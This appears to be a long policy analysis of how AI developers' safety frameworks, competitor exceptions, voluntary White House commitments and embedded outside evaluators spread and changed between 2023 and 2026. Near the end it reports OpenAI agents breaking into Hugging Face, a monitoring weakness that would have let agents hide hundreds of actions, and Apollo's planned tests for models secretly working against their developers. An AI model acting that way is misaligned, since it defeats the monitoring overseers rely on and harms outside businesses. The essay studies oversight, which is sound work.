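A developer could use a lottery to measure its own influence. Alder, for example, could list ten safety practices it already follows, pick five at random, and publicly urge other companies to adopt only those five. A year later, it could count how many practices from each group its rivals had adopted. Because the choice was random, a new law or an alarming incident would be as likely to favour the five practices Alder hadn't mentioned as the five it had endorsed. Ten practices are too few for a precise answer, and a rival such as Birch might copy some of the unmentioned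 ones after hiring Alder's engineers, but the result would still be better evidence than the order in which two chief executives posted.

### When an institution changes what people think others believe

Psychologists have also studied endorsements by institutions, though they measured the reactions of the public. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck asked whether a court can change people's own beliefs or only their perception of what others believe.

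Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) describes an experiment with 1,673 people, run before the American Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015. Some participants read an invented expert opinion that the court would very probably rule in favour, and others read that it very probably would not (Association for Psychological Science, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*). Those led to expect a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

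The researchers also surveyed 1,063 other people five times in the months around the real decision. After it, respondents thought public support was higher and would keep growing, and they still thought so weeks later. Their own opinions did not change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* described the rise in perceived support as twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years. That comparison is hard to interpret because people can revise their guesses about what others think much faster than their own convictions.

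The second study had no group that missed the news, so it could not separate the ruling's effect from that of the accompanying celebrations and press coverage. That distinction mattered in 2022, when the court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against majority opinion. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues conducted 5,489 interviews with a panel and 10,107 with separate samples, before and after the decision. After the ruling, respondents' estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the panel and 2.0 in the separate samples. People's sense of the norm had moved in the opposite direction from the ruling, probably because they saw so much coverage of the opposition to it.

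An endorsement of slower AI development could backfire similarly if the public mostly heard about the people attacking it. If it drew wide agreement, as the September essay did among chief executives, legislators might conclude that a rule would be popular, and a nervous engineer at Birch might find it easier to speak up. Public opinion could influence a rival through enforcers like these.

Neither court study measured whether anyone then acted differently, and Birch's executives probably already know what Alder thinks. A survey experiment on AI could tell a random half of its respondents that Anthropic supports compulsory testing, then ask all of them whether they want a law requiring it. This would measure Anthropic's influence on voters, but not whether Birch sent its next model to a laboratory.

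## How written safety frameworks spread and were then loosened, 2023 to 2026

People who argue that one AI developer can change what the others do usually cite the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. Developers weren't randomly assigned to hear about Anthropic's policy, so we have to judge its influence from the dates, the texts and the recollections of people who took part.

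A framework requires its developer to have safeguards in place before selling, or continuing to develop, a model with dangerous abilities. Some of these safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone would need to run it. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what later models could do.

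Most of the dates below come from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief. The final count comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework | 3 |
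| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 8 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks | 8 |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign a similar pledge | 15 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish their first frameworks | 17 |
| By October 2025 | xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver have also published | 25 or fewer |
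| December 2025 | METR counts twelve published policies | 27 |

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen in October 2025 because they included Shanghai AI Lab, which is not on METR's list.

### Anthropic's example or METR's idea

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared 90 days after Anthropic's policy. That is a short time for a company to agree on which dangers to test for, who will judge the results and what happens when a model fails. OpenAI may have started from Anthropic's text, but it may also have begun work before Anthropic published in September. It had promised the White House in July 2023, along with six other developers, to test models before release. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there was already a lot of interest in testing models for dangerous abilities.

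The new part was the link between a test result and a required safeguard, and that idea did not originate with Anthropic alone. Karnofsky writes that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch it, and METR also traces the concept to its own work that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise credits METR's proposal and "industry best practices" and does not name Anthropic as a source. A company might well prefer to credit a nonprofit over a competitor, so this acknowledgement would prove little on its own. But Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic, gives the same origin, though he also has an interest in an idea he helped to invent.

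METR's pitch may therefore have led both Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their frameworks. If METR had already persuaded OpenAI, the company would probably have published around December even if Anthropic never had.

But METR doesn't sell models, so only a developer such as Anthropic could show that a business could operate under such a policy. If Amodei is right that people at other companies pushed harder for a policy once Anthropic had published its own, Anthropic's early adoption probably made METR's proposal spread sooner.

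The texts are better evidence of a common idea than of copying from Anthropic. Anthropic wrote of "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind of "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI of "High" and "Critical" capability in "Tracked Categories". Three companies working from one outside proposal might well produce this mixture, but a company that copied another's framework and changed the wording could also have contributed to it. The closest match in METR's excerpts concerns biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". These versions date from May and April 2025 respectively, so they don't establish who borrowed from whom, and both companies consult some of the same kinds of expert.

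Microsoft grades dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same labels OpenAI used in its first framework. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and would have known that document well, so at least some of the copying was probably from OpenAI.

GovAI nevertheless believes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This is an informed judgement, and Anthropic's framework was the first available to follow, but GovAI doesn't list any borrowed passages. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* thanks "industry peers" for their insights, a phrase that could refer to Anthropic or to half a dozen other companies.

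Whatever the source, some parts of the frameworks spread further than others. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
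| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six companies included all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere included four, and its policy focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes. The three elements that every company adopted let each one choose how strict to be. Conditions for stopping work, which could make a company lose its place in the market, are missing from several policies. Counting twelve adopters therefore overstates how far Anthropic's practice spread.

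### Summit deadlines and a Chinese pledge

Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic describes the gap as "a few months". The summit better explains why the framework came out that week, though Google DeepMind had also had plenty of time to read two rivals' frameworks.

The British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul pledge. As Singer (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the governments wanted companies to identify the abilities they would treat as red lines and to plan what to do if a model crossed one. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

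Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published safety frameworks in February 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the second version of its own on 4 February. If the first three had each picked a month at random from the nine between the two summits, the chance of all three picking February would have been about 1 in 700. The summit deadline would explain why they published together, but Anthropic's example would not, because it had been available for 17 months.

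Anthropic still had some influence over Meta, probably mainly through governments. The governments asked for a kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, so companies couldn't easily dismiss the request as impractical. Karnofsky says one of the original aims was to make safety practices easier for governments to require. Believers in enforcers would expect governments to play this role, although these governments could punish a company only with embarrassment. That threat was enough for some signatories but not others, since at least eight of the twenty were missing from METR's list at the end of 2025.

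In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, had signed the earlier Seoul pledge, although the organisers had approached others. Singer found that the two pledges made similar promises, sometimes in identical language, about companies attacking their own models to find severe threats, being open about what the models can do, and setting up safety teams. He concludes that the Seoul pledge probably inspired the Chinese one directly. Similar evidence from shared wording is largely missing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

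The Chinese companies adopted only part of the Seoul pledge. The Seoul pledge centres on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one. The Chinese pledge has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a separate line on open-source models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. Singer suggests that the government might have found red lines too restrictive while it was relying on AI to strengthen the economy. As the idea passed from METR to Anthropic, then to Seoul and on to China, the promise to stop weakened more than the language did.

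An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the seventeen companies' 2024 pledge, and a think tank under the ministry announced it, so the companies did not simply decide to imitate their foreign competitors. In 2019 and 2020, the same alliance had drawn up a self-discipline pledge and recommendations that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese developer could reasonably have read the 2024 pledge as advance notice of regulation.

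Laws prompted some of the later documents. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those requirements. The causes are harder to separate for xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments and also accepted the safety chapter of the European code of practice.

The case for Anthropic's influence is therefore strongest for OpenAI's framework of December 2023, though METR also deserves credit and OpenAI may already have begun work of its own. Google DeepMind had the same examples to draw on and was also preparing for a summit. The Paris deadline best explains the frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and the Chinese state's influence best explains the Chinese pledge. If Anthropic had published nothing, METR might have found another first adopter some months later, and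 the governments in Seoul would have had fewer frameworks to cite.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

METR recognized from the start that rivals might not follow. Its introductory post from 2023, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals were creating unacceptable risks. If the company had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation, it might go on building more powerful models, but it would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

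Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks made some allowance, explicit or implied, for what competitors had released.

| Company | Date | How rivals' models affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | It might loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
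| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the top threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It compares a model with tools already available, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It counts only help beyond what public research and existing tools provide |
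| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |

OpenAI's exception is the most carefully drafted. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with a dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer, sharing information to back up that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", and that the revision divided safety experts.

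Rivals' conduct also affects OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through its ordinary procedure. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The three conditions do not apply to this step, so OpenAI could in principle accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without invoking the exception.

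These exceptions spread faster than the frameworks. Anthropic broadened its own exception in October 2024, and within six months five other companies had written something comparable. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks because of the dates should also blame it for the spread of exceptions. But the exceptions, like the frameworks, may have had other causes. METR had proposed an escape clause to everyone. DeepSeek's release of a powerful open model in January 2025 also gave American developers a common reason to plan for capable rivals with weak safeguards, since, as Singer notes, an earlier DeepSeek model had been easy to trick into ignoring its restrictions.

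The revisions also did not all go in the same direction. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the sentence about depending on others but kept a narrower provision, which lets it adjust the security of a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

### How two exceptions can lower both standards

Williams and colleagues point out that Alder would have to know a lot to be sure that an exception of this kind is harmless. The argument for the exception is that Alder protects nobody by refusing to help a terrorist who can already get the same help from Birch's model.

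Alder must first establish that Birch's model has the dangerous ability, which developers struggle to do even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with level 3 protections, it had not determined whether the model needed them. Alder must then establish that Birch's safeguards are weaker, though Birch may keep some of them secret and others may not show in the model's behaviour.

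Even if Alder is right on both points, lowering its own safeguards may still add to the danger. The terrorist may not know about Birch's model, or may find it harder to use. Someone might combine the two models to do what neither could do alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, also grow with the number of users. Alder's argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the chance for a single model.

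Suppose both companies have such an exception. Each blocks 90% of dangerous requests and promises to stay one percentage point more protective than the other. But neither can see all of the other's safeguards, so each underestimates the other's blocking rate by five percentage points.

| Step | Company that acts | What it believes its rival blocks | What it now blocks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 85% | 86% |
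| 2 | Birch | 81% | 82% |
| 3 | Alder | 77% | 78% |
| 4 | Birch | 73% | 74% |

After four steps, Alder blocks 78% and Birch 74%. At every step, each company sincerely believed it was the more careful of the two. Each could also have announced its changes publicly, as OpenAI's policy requires.

If each company promises to stay a margin *m* above its rival but underestimates the rival's level by *u*, it sets its new level at the rival's true level minus (*u* − *m*). Standards fall by *u* − *m* at every step, here 5 − 1 = 4 points, and stop falling only if *m* is at least as large as *u*. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would reduce *u*, and an outside body that tested both models could reduce it further. Without such a body, a company would be estimating its rival's safeguards when a low estimate would save it money.

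Anthropic's 2024 wording created another danger because it allowed the company to lower its safeguards when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. Suppose Alder expects Birch to release a poorly protected model in March and lowers its own safeguards in February. Birch had planned strong protections, but it can now cite Alder's weaker ones and drop them, making Alder's mistaken forecast come true.

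Williams and colleagues also describe a slower decline that can happen without anyone making a mistake. Each company permits itself an increase in risk that it considers too small to matter. If six developers each did this twice, adding 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe each time, the total would rise by 2.4 points, even though nobody had decided to accept an increase of that size.

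The other industries that compare risks this way mostly do so to keep standards from falling. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Anthropic's third version

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went beyond adding an exception and lowered its default safeguards. Its safety framework had previously started from strict safeguards that Anthropic might lower if rivals were careless. As GovAI explains, version 3.0 starts from more modest ones, which Anthropic will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

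Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. A second list covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Anthropic had previously presented some items on the second list as its own commitments, but it now wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

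An appendix covers three situations in which competitors' conduct would bind it to do more:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
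| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The second promise resembles Birch's choice in the assurance game. But Anthropic has to be confident about every competitor at once, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether any of these situations applies. Karnofsky himself expects little from the appendix and describes it as a signal of intentions. The third promise comes closer than anything else in these documents to a written commitment to race to the top, but it covers only improvements that are no more expensive for Anthropic than for the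 rival that made them.

In return for loosening its promises, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report on its models, including some that only its staff use. If part of its case for going ahead is that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, describe what it has done to seek regulation, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding but will grade its own progress against.

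Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Its second reason was that its tests were ambiguous, which even a long laboratory trial on biological risks had not resolved. Its third was that a single company might be unable to provide some of the security it had envisaged for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

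Karnofsky gives another reason, which has less to do with rivals. He had been pressing for the change since February 2025 because he thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company might have to stop work on it, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

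Karnofsky also denies that getting companies to pause voluntarily was a main purpose of the frameworks, and says he would have designed the first one far less ambitiously if he had known people would treat it as unbreakable. In December 2024 he had already argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should release rough safety policies early and revise them often, as they do with products. Google DeepMind had also called its own framework "exploratory". Still, Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

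GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw some value in the company admitting it. But they also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report that finds high risk and defends going ahead would cause less alarm. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, was harsher in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He blamed the developers for the race itself, because they had not pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

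### Whether the retreat spread

GovAI feared that rivals would follow Anthropic in loosening their commitments, while Karnofsky welcomed the prospect. He used to think that companies would compete over the wording of their policies and that the wording would then improve their conduct. He now expects committed staff at some companies to do good work in the spirit of their policies, and other companies to feel pressure to match the parts that outsiders can see. If he is right, whether a rival starts publishing risk assessments as detailed as Anthropic's matters more than whether it copies version 3.0.

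OpenAI's most visible change that summer was to tighten its safeguards. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced work. In August it found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, and it kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Its framework calls for safeguards at that level even during development, so OpenAI followed its written policy even though doing so delayed its work.

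It is hard to say how much credit the policy deserves, since a company whose agents had just attacked another business would probably have tightened security anyway. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A developer that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches their highest threshold could make them stricter or more convenient for itself. The episode is still evidence against the idea that Anthropic's retreat in February had set off a general collapse by August.

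Anthropic also kept revising its policy. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

### What restraint by one company achieves

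Anthropic's defence of its revision depends on whether a careful developer makes the world safer by stopping alone. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each serve half of all users, and Birch is less careful. The yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 2% if everyone used Alder's model and 6% if everyone used Birch's. With users split evenly, the chance is about 4%. If Alder withdraws its model as a precaution and all its users move to Birch's, the chance rises to 6%.

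But if Birch is a year behind, Alder's users have nothing comparable to switch to. The only remaining risk comes from Birch's existing half of the market, so the chance falls to 3%. This is why Anthropic kept a promise to delay when it has a clear lead. The defence is therefore strongest when several developers are closely matched and the one that stops is the most careful of them, though every developer is inclined to believe that it is the most careful.

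Karnofsky doubts that a pause would also persuade others to act, at least in the political climate of early 2026. He thinks a company that stopped alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that an offer to end the race is more credible from the company in the lead than from one that has dropped out. That is a good reason for a cautious company to stay near the front, but it doesn't settle when the company should make the offer.

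He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too, but they would still prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing. His point seems to be that some of the trailing companies would not. If Birch would rather race than see both companies slow down, no promise from Alder, however credible, would persuade it to pause, and only an enforcer could stop it.

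A legal comparison raises a problem for this defence. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who has worked in five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mining company could say that he would have fallen ill even if it had protected him. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway. A developer that lowered its safeguards because others had done so might end up making the same argument, and its earlier, stricter policy would be evidence that it had known about the danger.

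In 2026 both leading developers held back work, though no written promise to each other required it. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety, and said this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any security incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports both decisions. Months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so the written policies were a poor guide to what either company would do, in this case because both acted more cautiously than their policies required.

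Neither delay proves that a unilateral pause works, since each lasted only weeks. OpenAI drew a conclusion close to Anthropic's. It complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Around the start of December it proposed common standards, so that companies taking more precautions would not fall behind, but it did not say who would enforce them.

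## Whether developers that agree then act: audited pledges and outside evaluators

Outsiders share OpenAI's complaint that it couldn't see what standards its rivals applied. Developers have made several safety promises together, and anyone checking whether they kept them has to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they made to the American government. Fifteen signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each agreed to attack its own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report problems, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what its models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI to help address major social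 problems.

In the first version of the pledges, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose next model only equalled GPT-4 could have skipped the testing without breaking its pledge. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 accepted a version that covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

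The White House had not specified what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One of the four indicators for the commitment on risks to society, for example, was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

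The researchers accepted only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

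Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate sound or images, so they were unlikely to lose points. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average would fall to about 47%. Every company also earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which helps to advertise them.

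The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, none earned full marks, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the other five companies earned at most two of the three points each, so the average could not have been above 21%.) The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report problems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

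These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Some secrecy about security is also sensible. But at least one company had published something about each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more without making their weights easier to steal.

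The scoring could be too generous as well. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### What the companies might have done anyway

Even a perfect score would not prove that the promises had changed anything. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), six of the seven original signatories had described what they had done since signing, and their answers showed more red-teaming and more labelling of AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, a co-author of the study, had told the magazine it was unclear whether they would have done these things without the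 commitments.

Suppose Birch satisfied 18 of the 30 indicators before it signed and 20 at the end of 2024. It would score 67%, but the promise could explain only the two indicators it added, and a new customer's demands might explain those instead. Wang and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because they scored the companies only once, after they had signed, and scored no companies that never signed.

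The gap in scores between earlier and later signers supports Bommasani's doubt. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and the researchers suspect the July group's business practices already suited the commitments better.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This gap could reflect influence between developers. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so its members may have learned from one another. But the members also include the largest and richest developers, which could more easily afford safety teams and people to write about their work.

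### The promise of employee-like access

Amodei's September 2026 promise is easier to track because it concerned a single measure. He proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training processes. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, however, these evaluators would have no government authority and would rely on the company they were assessing for access.

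Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to this immediately, whatever others did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other leading developers were vaguer, although Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) treated several of their replies as part of a convergence among rivals.

| Developer | What its leader said in September | Signed the White House accord? | Outside assessment, by early December |
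|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei promised employee-like access | Yes | Chose Accenture and opened talks with METR |
| OpenAI | Altman promised the same | Yes | Signed agreements with four assessors |
| Google | Hassabis said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a standards body | Yes | Agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Meta | Zuckerberg argued that customers already give developers a reason to be careful | Yes | Agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
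| xAI | Musk agreed with Amodei and reshared his own proposal that developers review one another's models before release | Yes | Agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of entities to control oversight | No | Not a party to the December deadlines |

A developer may have done more than the table records. Still, only Altman responded to Amodei by making the same promise, so OpenAI is the best place to look for an effect on a rival's practice.

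### An evaluator that is also a customer

Anthropic named its first evaluator six days after the essay. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic repeated that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but said it was still working out many of the details.

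Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic's. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other company. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluations. If Faculty's staff found a reason to delay the next Claude model, their report could disrupt a product that much of their own firm relies on and upset a client that pays for their work.

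Accenture has a reason to be honest, since it plans to evaluate other developers and a missed danger would damage that business. Accounting firms have the same incentive, and it has not always kept them honest. A client can also tell immediately if an evaluator is being difficult, while the public may not learn for years that it was too lenient.

Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem and said that money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also discussing an arrangement in which METR would fund its own participation. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but this answers only part of the critics' complaint about its ties to Anthropic.

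An evaluator nobody objects to would be hard to find, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have mostly worked with the few companies that build them. Several evaluators with different ties would be safer than one. Anthropic said its agreement with Accenture was not exclusive and that it would name other evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, but its announcement gave outsiders little way to check the promise. It did not specify what the evaluators could see or how they would report their findings.

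### What OpenAI was already doing

OpenAI gave outside researchers access before Altman made any promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its AI agents, CNA reported. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company gave them devices that stayed in the building.

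During the visit, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

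The researchers who separately reviewed the Hugging Face incident initially spent only two days at OpenAI, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Evaluators based inside a company would still need enough people and time to review the material they can access.

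### Four agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems. The table compares them with the summer's pilot.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, July to August | How OpenAI monitors its agents | Two researchers for three weeks; only a broad public summary |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six researchers for four months; two public reports; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
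| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

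The agreements go well beyond the pilot. If both teams worked full time, Apollo's six people would spend about 104 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with six person-weeks for METR and Redwood in the summer. OpenAI also gave Apollo the right to explain publicly how its access was limited, a right Apollo described as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not provoke models into trying to subvert it, that models have not tried while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, including which questions it could not answer. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold information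 merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

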